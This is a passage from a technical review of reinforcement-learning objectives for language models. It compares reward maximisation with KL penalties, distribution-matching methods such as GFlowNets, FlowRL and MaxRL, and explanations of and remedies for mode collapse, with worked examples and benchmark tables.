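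Proving that a policy is robust to something is also easy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any collection of possible reward functions, there is a single reward such that maximizing it plus an entropy bonus yields the policy with the best worst-case performance over the collection. But the proof builds that reward from the robust policy's log probabilities, so one has to solve the robust problem first.

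The robustness defence also assumes that the designer should prepare for the worst case. A designer who can assign probabilities to the possible reward functions could average them and maximise the expected result, which is the standard objective with an averaged reward and no penalty. The defence therefore applies only to a designer who can't assign such probabilities or is averse to relying on them. Even this designer's goal is the true reward, so as the designer learns more about it, the opponent should have less freedom and β should shrink towards zero.

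### Axioms for random choice

Economists have studied which patterns of choice fit an objective with a cost of this kind. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki, 2015) considers people whose choices from the same menu vary from one occasion to the next. It characterises when their choice probabilities maximise expected utility minus a sum of convex costs, one for each option's probability. One of the paper's two conditions rules out certain cycles, much as transitivity does for ordinary preferences. The other generalises Duncan Luce's condition that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

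The penalised objective satisfies Luce's condition exactly if the reference gives responses the same relative weights in every menu. The odds between two responses then depend only on their own reference probabilities and rewards.

In a familiar counterexample to this condition, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If the commuter is indifferent between the buses, Luce's condition gives each option a third, so driving falls from a half to a third even though the commuter has gained no meaningfully different option. Entropy bonuses have the same defect, because an answer gains probability just by having many paraphrases. A KL penalty avoids it if the reference splits the red bus's original share between the two buses. But the red bus's reference weight then changes when the blue bus is added,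 so the choices no longer satisfy Luce's condition, which was supposed to justify the formula.

The axioms also don't determine the reference. The penalty β KL(p||ref) is the average under p of β log p − β log ref. The second term's average is linear in p, so we can move it into the reward. A person who maximises reward with a KL penalty therefore makes the same choices as one who maximises reward with an entropy bonus and an extra reward of β log ref(y) for each response. We can't tell from choices on a fixed menu whether this person values closeness to the reference or just likes responses that are common under it.

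Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) supports a different use of KL divergence. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed that a decision-maker who distrusts a model of the economy should evaluate each plan by its worst case, after adding a KL penalty for departing from the model. Many other measures of distance would also produce cautious behaviour. Strzalecki found that Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle singles out KL. This principle, which is closely related to independence, says that the choice between two plans must not depend on events in which they give the same result.

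The divergence in Strzalecki's theorem is between two sets of beliefs about the world, and it doesn't penalise the plan. With a single kind of uncertainty, the formula reduces to the cautious form of exponential utility, which an expected utility maximiser could also have. The theorem therefore doesn't justify penalising a policy for its distance from a reference.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki show that someone with their kind of cost behaves like a person who is unsure of their own utility and averse to that uncertainty. This is the robustness defence again, but derived from choices. It makes deliberate randomness coherent for a person who doesn't know whether A or B is better, but it gives a designer who knows they are equally good no reason to give up anything to randomize between them.

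## Matching a target distribution instead of maximising reward

Maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to matching a target distribution determined by the reward, the reference policy and β. A designer can instead directly specify the probability each response should have and train the policy to match those probabilities. Randomness is then part of the goal, so the designer needs a reason to choose one distribution over another.

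### Candidates for the target

The table shows several possible targets for the prompt with five answers, of which the first three are correct.

| Target | Probabilities | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Uniform over correct answers | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Proportional to reward | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Proportional to exp(reward/β), with β = 0.5 | 0.306, 0.306, 0.306, 0.041, 0.041 | 92% |
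| The same, multiplied by the reference | 0.176, 0.388, 0.317, 0.060, 0.060 | 88% |
| Set by the user (an example) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 100% |

When rewards are 0 or 1, sampling in proportion to reward means choosing evenly among the correct answers. When rewards are graded, the choice is no longer even. Suppose answer 1 is unusually elegant and earns 3, while answers 2 and 3 earn 1 each. Answer 1 is then chosen 60% of the time under sampling in proportion to reward, and 96% of the time under sampling in proportion to exp(reward/0.5). Adding 1 to every reward lowers the 60% to 50% but leaves the 96% unchanged. Doubling every original reward instead leaves the 60% unchanged but raises the 96% to 99.9%.

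The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not fix the zero or the unit of utility, so preferences between gambles determine neither target distribution. Sampling in proportion to reward requires a meaningful zero, and sampling in proportion to the exponential of reward requires a meaningful unit, which β supplies.

The filtered model suits a designer who wants to keep the reference's proportions, for instance because they reflect how people write. Choosing evenly among correct answers suits one who considers them equally good and wants variety, but the result depends on what counts as one answer. If every string counts separately, solutions with many paraphrases gain probability, as they do under an entropy bonus.

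Sampling in proportion to reward is useful in the search for new molecules. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) studies a task where a model scores each candidate by how well it should bind to a protein. The score is only a prediction, so a chemist who can test many candidates has good reason to want a varied batch of promising ones. But if one molecule scores 1 and a million others score 0.01, sampling in proportion to the score picks the best one about once in 10,000 draws. Researchers therefore often raise the score to a power. With a power of 4, the best molecule's share of draws rises to 99%.

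A user may also care about the proportions of different responses. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) mentions simulated survey respondents and synthetic data as examples. If 30% of a population supports a policy, only the share of supporters among the simulated respondents can be right or wrong, not any single reply. Wanting particular proportions violates the independence axiom, as does wanting even coverage in pooled exploration data, but the violation is reasonable when someone will use the responses together.

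### Turning a target into a reward

A divergence measures a whole distribution, while policy-gradient training needs a number for each response. The gradient of the divergence supplies one. For a fixed target t and a policy p, reducing the forward KL is the same as following the ordinary policy gradient with a reward of

t(y)/p(y) − 1

which the trainer recalculates as the policy changes. Suppose the policy starts at the reference and the target is the user's 50%, 25% and 25%. Answer 1 then earns 0.50/0.10 − 1 = 4, answers 2 and 3 earn 0.14 and 0.39, and both wrong answers earn −1. As answer 1 becomes more common its reward falls, and it reaches zero at the target. The drawback is noise: a response with a target probability of one half that the policy produces once in a million attempts earns about 500,000 when it finally appears.

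Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman brought this approach, known as distributional policy gradients, to controlled text generation in 2021. Users define the target by stating constraints, such as the share of biographies that should be about women. According to *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), Tomasz Korbak and three co-authors later contrasted the approach with reward maximisation and used it to limit the loss of existing abilities during fine-tuning.

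Kulkarni and colleagues apply the idea to categories of response, such as the language an answer is written in. They sample a group of responses to each prompt, count the responses in each category, and derive a reward from one of four divergences. The table shows the reward for a category with a target share of 20%.

| Divergence | Reward | If the share is 10% | If the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
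| Squared distance | t − p | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL | t/p − 1 | 1.00 | 19.00 |
| Reverse KL | log(t/p) | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon (average KL to the midpoint m) | ½ log(m/p) | 0.20 | 1.18 |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on school and competition mathematics, with solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and on programming problems, with solutions in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The original model nearly always chose English or Python, so they first used supervised training to make all five options common. One target distribution gave each language a fifth of the solutions. The other excluded two languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and gave the remaining three a third each. The total reward combined correctness with the distribution reward.

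When trained on correctness alone, the model wrote mainly in Chinese on the school problems, Spanish on the competition problems and Python on the programming problems. With each of the four distribution rewards, it used the five languages almost equally in mathematics. The target that excluded two languages was harder to match, and reverse KL fitted it best in all three tasks. In programming, its typical Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.006, compared with 0.095 for squared distance. But forward KL did best in a simpler test where all five options were correct, and the experiments don't show why.

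Typical accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness alone. Some drop is unsurprising when the target moves a model away from the programming languages it handles best. But the model also chose which language to use for each problem, so the scores don't separate this effect from a general loss of skill.

In some runs, a wanted language also fell to under 2% of responses. If all the responses in a group are in one language, they all get the same distribution reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average, which leaves no signal to bring the missing languages back.

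A user must also decide whether the proportions should hold within each prompt or across many prompts. Kulkarni and colleagues count within each prompt, but they note that the counts can also be pooled. A model that answers all algebra questions in Hindi and all geometry questions in French could meet a pooled target but miss the per-prompt target on every prompt.

Arabi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to sample from distributions described in the prompt. When the prompt described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, still about eight times the target. The reward for each response is twice the gap between the target share of its outcome and that outcome's share among the other responses in the group. Counting the response itself would inflate the apparent share of rare outcomes most,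 which would push the model towards common ones.

### Generative flow networks

Often the designer can score a response x but can't compute its target probability, because that requires summing the scores of all possible responses. Generative flow networks learn this sum, Z, along with the policy. Suppose Z litres of water flow from a starting point and divide at each partly built response among the possible next steps, in the proportions the policy gives. If every finished response x receives litres equal to its score, R(x), then following the policy produces x with probability R(x)/Z.

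Text is a simple case because only one sequence of tokens leads to each response. The balance condition is Z × p(y) = R(y), and a loss called trajectory balance measures how far it is from holding:

[log Z + log p(y) − log R(y)]²

The loss is zero for every response only if the probabilities are proportional to R. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, Z must then equal the sum of R over all responses.

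Molecules are more complicated because several sequences of steps can build the same one. Suppose a two-part object can be AA, AB or BB, all equally good. The parts can be attached in either order, so there are two ways to make AB and one way to make each of the others. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and a final reward of log R would make all four paths equally likely, so half the objects would be AB. Tiapkin and colleagues correct this with a backward policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible previous steps. Either part of AB could have come first, so the correction adds log ½ to the reward for each path to AB. This halves the weight of each of those paths, and the three objects become equally likely.

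They prove that with this correction, a flow network's policy is exactly the optimal policy of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The result requires a fixed backward policy, an entropy bonus with weight 1 and no discounting. For text, the extra rewards are all zero, so trajectory balance and entropy-regularised learning have the same optimum without the correction.

When the current policy generates the data, half the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss equals the gradient of the reverse KL from policy to target. Log Z acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise without changing the average gradient. With data from another policy, the loss is still zero when the trained policy matches the target, but the updates differ from those of the reverse KL.

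### FlowRL and GFlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply trajectory balance to language models and present it as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution. Their target is the reference multiplied by the exponential of a scaled reward, which is also the target of a reverse KL penalty. In the notation used here, the loss for a response is the square of

log Z − [R − β log(p/ref)]/β

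The square brackets contain the net reward of the penalised objective. The loss is zero when every response has the same net reward, which is the condition that defines the penalised optimum. Zhu and colleagues are therefore drawing a contrast with training that has no penalty or a very weak one.

Their own target is also very sharp. They subtract the average reward in each group, divide by the standard deviation, and multiply by 15. With verifiable rewards, this adds roughly 30 or more to the log-odds of a correct response. They also divide log-probabilities by response length to keep training stable. For responses of equal length, this is the same as multiplying the reward by the number of tokens, so at 1,000 tokens the increase is about 30,000. A policy that matched this target would almost never give a wrong answer to a prompt that the reference can solve. Its variety would come from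 the reference's mix of correct answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that the network that learns log Z contributes nothing useful. When they replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy rose slightly. The network also made training unstable, with gradients above a million in 55 of 421 steps. Their method, GFlowRL, replaces the network with the group's average of R/β − log(p/ref) and limits the influence of outlying responses. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, and a language model's rating of how varied the responses were. PPO is an older algorithm that GRPO is based on.

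| Method | Accuracy | Variety (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2% | |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues report 48.4% for FlowRL, 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. FlowRL also led on three programming benchmarks, but PPO and GRPO both beat it on one of the six mathematics benchmarks at both model sizes.

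The result with random noise makes sense if log Z is only a baseline, because noise unrelated to the response does not change the average gradient. The group average in GFlowRL is also a baseline. In the five-answer example with β = 0.5, the group average would be 1.0 at the start of training, while the true log Z is 1.43, but this difference does not affect the average update.

Without the length adjustment and the limit on outliers, GFlowRL with fresh data is ordinary policy-gradient training with the K1 estimator of the KL penalty in the reward. The GRPO objective that Zhu and colleagues describe instead has the K3 estimator in the loss, which performed worse in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Removing the limit on outliers lowered GFlowRL's accuracy to 37.0%, and removing a correction for old data lowered FlowRL's to 26.7%. These effects are as large as the gaps between methods, so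 the scores are weak evidence that matching a distribution is better than maximising a penalised reward.

Zhu and colleagues had the judge rate variety across all responses to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and most of those responses were wrong. So a high rating shows that a model tries different approaches, but the model may not find different correct solutions.

### Maximising the log-probability of success

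Another method fits the policy to a target that comes from the policy itself. Let s be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Conditioning the policy on success divides the probability of every correct response by s, so

KL(policy given success || policy) = log(1/s) = −log s.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that maximising log s is a form of distribution matching.

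This target changes with the policy. If the policy always gives answer 1, conditioning on success doesn't change it, so the divergence is zero. Like maximising expected reward, maximising log s therefore doesn't favour one always-correct policy over another.

The two objectives differ in how they weigh prompts against each other. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, expand the logarithm as

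log s = −[(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …]

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, the gradient of log s is

∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term is the gradient of expected reward, so Tajwar and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. Each later term gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves. The table shows how much weight each method gives to an increase in s. GRPO's weighting differs because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

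| Current success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | First 16 terms | log s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Their method, MaxRL, needs only a small change to the code. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of the correct responses and divides by the number of samples, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct responses. If 2 of 16 responses are correct, each counts for 1/2 instead of 1/16. With N samples, this estimates the first N terms of the series without bias. *RL2ML* (2026) writes the corresponding objective as pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to log s, whereas in ordinary training they only reduce noise.

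In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than a standard expected-reward method with 128 samples. Tajwar and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons. It was also 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO at finding correct answers by repeated sampling with a perfect checker. But higher pass@k needn't mean more varied correct answers, and MaxRL requires rewards of 0 or 1.

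Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective because it is standard in supervised learning. It is a questionable measure of what users want. If s is the success rate on a prompt, the sum of log s over all prompts is the log of the probability that one attempt at every prompt succeeds, and few users need every attempt to succeed. Suppose training could raise one prompt's success rate from 50% to 60% or another's from 1% to 5%. The second change increases log s by 1.61 and the first by 0.18, but someone who asks each question once gains more from the first. Log s makes more sense as a training objective, because it keeps rare successes from having too little influence.

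### Several samples as one action

Pass@k is still an expected reward if one treats the k samples as a single action that earns 1 when any of them is correct. The model must usually draw the samples independently, so it can't take its earlier attempts into account.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by training a model to list several different answers in one response. It gives the example of a patient with abdominal pain and fever who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose appendicitis is the right diagnosis in 60% of such cases, and the model can't tell the cases apart.

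| Training objective | Share of "appendicitis" answers | One answer correct | At least one of two correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Pass@2 | 60% | 52% | 76% |
| Average log s | 60% | 52% | 76% |
| Two different answers in one response | | | 100% |

Maximising either pass@2 or log s leads the model to give each diagnosis as often as it is correct. This helps a doctor who reads two independent samples but not one who reads only the first. Under pass@4, the best share of appendicitis answers falls to 53%. A model that lists both diagnoses does better than any of these mixtures, without randomness.

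Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses at a time. Its coverage of the accepted diagnoses was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer, and it used 43% fewer tokens. However, its first answer was less accurate, at 42% instead of 50%. The choice of objective should therefore depend on how many answers someone will read.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

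Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish more generally between evidence and divergence objectives. Both use a "desire distribution" over what the agent will observe. An evidence objective maximises the average log-probability of the agent's observations under this distribution. A divergence objective minimises the reverse KL divergence from the agent's predicted distribution of observations to the desire distribution.

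Suppose someone's desire distribution is tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. Under the evidence objective, tea every morning scores log 0.7, or −0.36, while a 70–30 mixture scores −0.61, so the best policy is always tea. Under the divergence objective, the mixture is best because it has zero divergence, while constant tea has a divergence of 0.36. The two objectives differ by the entropy of the observations. If the desire distribution is proportional to exp(reward), the evidence objective is expected reward, and the divergence objective adds an entropy bonus on the agent's observations, not its actions.

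Millidge and colleagues argue that divergence objectives, unlike evidence objectives, produce information-seeking. The entropy of the observations is the sum of the information they carry about hidden facts and the noise that would remain if the agent knew those facts. An agent that increases this entropy may therefore gather information.

An agent that matches a target distribution may also gather only noise. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. One lamp is red when the switch is on and green when it is off, while a broken lamp shows red or green at random. If the desire distribution is half red and half green, looking at either lamp gives a divergence of zero, although only the first reveals the switch position. In the formula of Millidge and colleagues, another term exactly cancels the information gained from the first lamp, because its colour is certain once the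 agent knows the switch position, while the desire distribution is an even mix.

Maximising expected reward can also lead an agent to seek information. In the example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, the plan with the highest expected return is to try the uncertain action once to learn its reward. Millidge and colleagues analyse fixed sequences of actions, where the agent has no use for information because it can't react to what it learns.

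Divergence objectives could also explain probability matching, which psychologists often observe. If one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10%, many people choose the first about 90% of the time, although always choosing it would win more often. A divergence objective can produce this behaviour only with a suitable desire distribution. Choosing the better option 90% of the time wins 82% of the time, so the explanation requires a person who wants to win exactly 82% of the time. Someone who wanted to win every time would always choose the better option.

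### Someone still has to choose the target

As this example shows, none of these methods can explain where a goal comes from or why it is right, because the target distribution already states the goal. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the desire distribution comes from outside the theory, because Bayesian inference contains no goals.

For a single prompt, a target distribution can contain the same kind of information as a reward. If a target t gives every answer a nonzero probability, then maximising the reward R(y) = β log t(y) plus an entropy bonus of weight β gives exactly t. With five possible answers, the target and the reward with its entropy bonus each have four free numbers. The target has four because its probabilities must add up to 1. The rewards have three once their zero and unit are fixed, and β is the fourth.

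In practice, the choice between a target distribution and a reward depends on which one the designer knows. Someone simulating a survey may know the proportions from census data but have no sensible way to score a single reply. Someone with a set of unit tests knows which programs are correct but may have no opinion about how often each should appear. A reward suits the second case because all mixtures of correct programs score the same. A single target distribution would count every mixture except one as an error, so the designer would have to either invent the proportions or accept those of the reference policy.

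## Why reward-trained models lose variety

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on a few of the many good responses to a prompt. Researchers have reported it after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, creative writing and molecule design, but they disagree about the cause. The objective may have a narrow optimum, so that even perfect training would produce a narrow policy. Alternatively, the optimum may be varied, but the model cannot represent it, and the best policies it can represent are narrow. Or the policy may lose variety during training, even though the objective and the model both allow a varied policy.

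Pass@k depends only on how often the policy succeeds on each prompt, so a loss of variety among correct answers does not by itself reduce it. But a model that has concentrated on one method may fail every time on a new problem that needs another, which would lower pass@k.

### When the optimum is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the training objective. At a penalty strength of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about 10⁴³, and an advantage of 0.01 multiplies them by 22,000. A reward model that scores essays or chat replies can easily give scores that differ by this much to two responses people would like equally. With graded rewards and a weak penalty, a perfectly trained model would therefore produce the top-scoring response almost every time.

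Verifiable rewards are different because all correct answers get the same reward. At every β, the optimum therefore keeps their relative odds from the reference model, so rare correct answers stay rare. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a lack of variety, since they want all good responses to be likely. But the optimum's mix of correct answers is no narrower than the reference's, so if training narrows that mix, the optimum is not the cause. The optimum also succeeds at least as often as the reference on every prompt, so pass@k cannot fall for any k.

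One of their experiments shows this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The untrained model is more likely to print 1. At several penalty strengths, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up printing only one number. Most of those settled on 1, and the others presumably on 2. The optimum would have kept the untrained model's odds, so it cannot explain a run that ends on 2.

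Their remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the optimum. It picks the good response that is most likely under the reference as an anchor, z, and replaces the reward of every good response y with

R(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(y)].

The bonus for rare responses exactly cancels their lower reference probability. In the example with five answers, three of them correct, the anchor is answer 2. At β = 0.5, the reward rises from 1 to 1.39 for answer 1 and to 1.10 for answer 3. Each correct answer then has a probability of 0.302 in the target distribution. At β = 0.001, the bonus for answer 1 is only 0.0008, which training noise could easily hide. In the two-number task, however, many MARA runs trained the model to print 1 and 2 almost equally often, in the correct format.

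### When the model cannot represent the target

If a model cannot represent the target distribution, training produces a different policy. When β is small, the policy that training produces depends almost entirely on how often each candidate is correct. Dymetman compares two policies for the prompt with five answers. The first is close to the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time. The second gives answer 3 on 88% of attempts and is wrong 2% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy has the higher penalised reward whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

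Dymetman argues that language models face this choice in practice. A model can give the same correct answer every time by memorising just one sequence of tokens, but to match the filtered model, it needs the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. For some simple checkers, no model of the usual kind can match the filtered model.

An experiment small enough to calculate exactly illustrates the argument. Each response is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference is correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first.

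| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy starts near 3.1 at large β, and the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. At the smallest values of β, the policy is almost always correct but far from the filtered model, with a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.67. Dymetman found another bigram policy only 0.37 from the filtered model. Eight random reference policies all gave the same pattern.

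The bigram policies that match the filtered model more closely are not clearly better. The one with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, hardly more often than the reference. A user who wants correct answers would prefer the collapsed policy.

The limits of the bigram model also don't explain the last stage of the collapse, from three sequences to one. A bigram policy can be correct every time and still produce three sequences, by picking the first token at random and copying it twice. If it produces them in the same proportions as the reference, its KL divergence is minus the log of their combined reference probability, which is smaller than the divergence of a policy that produces only one of them. Three sequences therefore score higher than one at every positive β, so the final drop to a single sequence is a failure of optimisation. If the three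 sequences are equally likely under the reference, the difference in score is only β log 3, or 0.011 at β = 0.01.

Dymetman also tried a less restricted model that can represent the filtered model exactly. It also collapsed when β was small and training began from the reference. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Collapse can therefore happen without a restricted model, though a restriction can make it worse. Such a restriction also could not explain the runs that printed only one number, since MARA showed that the same model can print both numbers equally often.

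### How training separates equally good answers

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes collapse to the updates themselves. A policy samples its more probable answers more often, so those answers receive more of the reinforcement.

To isolate this effect, suppose the policy stores one number, called a logit, for each answer, and gives answer i a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ). Suppose also that training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps. Each logit then changes at the rate

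dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − average reward).

The factor pᵢ is the source of the trouble. With a verifiable reward, the average reward is 1 − w, where w is the probability of a wrong answer. For two correct answers, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) w.

When two answers earn the same reward, training still increases the probability of the more common one relative to the other. This drift is proportional to w, the probability of a wrong answer, so it fades as wrong answers become rare.

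With two correct answers and one wrong answer, the equations have an exact solution. Dividing the equation for z₁ by the equation for z₂ shows that exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) stays constant. The sum of the three logits is also constant. These two constants determine the odds at each failure rate. The table starts from probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 for the correct answers and 0.5 for the wrong one.

| Probability of a wrong answer | Odds between correct answers, ordinary gradient | Odds, natural gradient |
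|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 38 | 1.5 |

Late in training, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the odds grow in proportion to the square root of t, so making the odds ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much training. The odds grow without limit, so collapse eventually happens, but slowly.

Sinha and colleagues claim that the odds between answers grow exponentially, even when the answers have equal rewards. They argue that once one answer receives a larger update than another, the log-odds rise steadily. That would require the difference between the updates to stay above some fixed size, but for tied answers it shrinks to zero as w does. The odds could still grow exponentially if something else keeps the failure rate high, for example if the network cannot learn to avoid certain mistakes.

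The last column of the table uses the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its logits. This removes the factor pᵢ, so each logit changes at the rate rᵢ − average reward, and the log-odds of two answers change at a rate equal to their difference in reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probabilities, and a policy that starts at the reference approaches the filtered model. Both methods maximise expected reward and reach a success rate of 100%, but only the ordinary gradient loses variety, so the objective alone can't be the cause.

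The optimisers used for language models follow neither rule exactly. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which speeds up the changes. With large groups of samples and a single prompt, the odds at any given failure rate are the same as they would be without this division, but they grow roughly in proportion to t. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the reference, but its strength is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 it balances the drift only once wrong answers are rarer than about one in a thousand.

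Random sampling reduces variety further. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated a policy with three correct outputs. Even when all three started with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever happened to appear most often in the early samples, until that output dominated. Rare answers can also drop out of training altogether. An answer with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and training doesn't reinforce it in the rest. Such chance effects could explain why a model that favours 1 sometimes ends up always printing 2.

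Sinha and colleagues add a case in which one of two equally rewarded outcomes is easier to reach. In their grid, 35 paths lead to A and 7 to B. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training but ended up at A almost every time. If all 42 paths were equally likely, the policy would reach A five times out of six, so the number of paths accounts for only part of the imbalance.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

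Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Strictly speaking, this does not define an objective to maximise. The average of r/p under the policy is the sum of all the rewards, which is the same for every policy that gives each outcome some probability. The method works because the code treats p as a constant when it computes the gradient. Write R for the sum of the rewards over all outcomes, and tᵢ for rᵢ/R. The logits then follow

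dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢR = R (tᵢ − pᵢ).

The gradient of the forward KL divergence KL(t||p) with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ − tᵢ. Inverse probability scaling is therefore gradient descent on the forward KL, with a speed set by R and a target t proportional to reward. Sinha and colleagues present it as a correction to expected-return training, but it replaces reward maximisation with distribution matching. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target splits probability evenly among the correct outcomes.

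The method also needs a way to recognise when two responses have the same outcome, because it estimates p by counting outcomes within each group of samples. If the algorithm counts distinct strings instead, and every response is worded differently, all the frequencies are equal and the correction disappears.

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a finite list of valid answers, such as finding every causal graph that fits a set of observations. They trained Gemma-3 4B and measured what share of the valid answers its samples included.

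| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large differences, although the figure for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of settings, whose results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. Their evidence from molecule design is weaker. In 5,000 evaluations on one task, the baseline method, REINVENT, found about one acceptable molecule, while the new method found 1,478. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments with a reward from the same source, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first hundred, so a poor baseline run may account for much of the gap.

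The method of Lochab and colleagues has almost the same target. It maximises

log s − τ KL(u||q),

where s is the probability of a correct answer, q is the policy conditioned on being correct, and u is the even split among correct answers. At τ = 1, this equals minus the forward KL from u to the whole policy. Smaller values of τ give less weight to evenness. The method divides by the model's own probability for each response instead of counting repeats, so it can handle free text, but it may reward unusual wording as much as a new idea.

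### Forward and reverse KL in different roles

A common explanation for collapse is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that it leads a policy to concentrate on one cluster of good responses, while forward KL is "mode-covering" and therefore preferable. GX-Chen and colleagues reject this explanation as it applies to KL penalties, whereas Dymetman recommends forward KL. These positions are compatible because they involve different uses of a divergence and different assumptions about the model.

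| Use of the divergence | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the reference | Tied answers keep their reference odds at the optimum | Tied answers keep their reference odds at the optimum |
| Loss for matching a target the model can represent | The optimum is the target | The optimum is the target |
| Loss for matching a target the model can't represent | Often concentrates on part of the target | Covers the whole target, but may add many wrong answers |

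The familiar picture of a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks comes from the last row. Minimising the reverse KL tends to put the curve on one peak, and minimising the forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this contrast disappears when the model can give any probability to each outcome. The bigram experiment uses a restricted model, so the direction of the KL matters there, and a model that covers every correct sequence also produces many incorrect ones.

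When the target is the filtered model, reverse KL itself can't be the loss, because it is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers some probability. According to Dymetman, a co-author of the work, Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) trained models toward the filtered model using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Divergences closer to forward KL gave more varied solutions, while those closer to reverse KL gave more reliable ones. This trade-off is consistent with the last row of the table.

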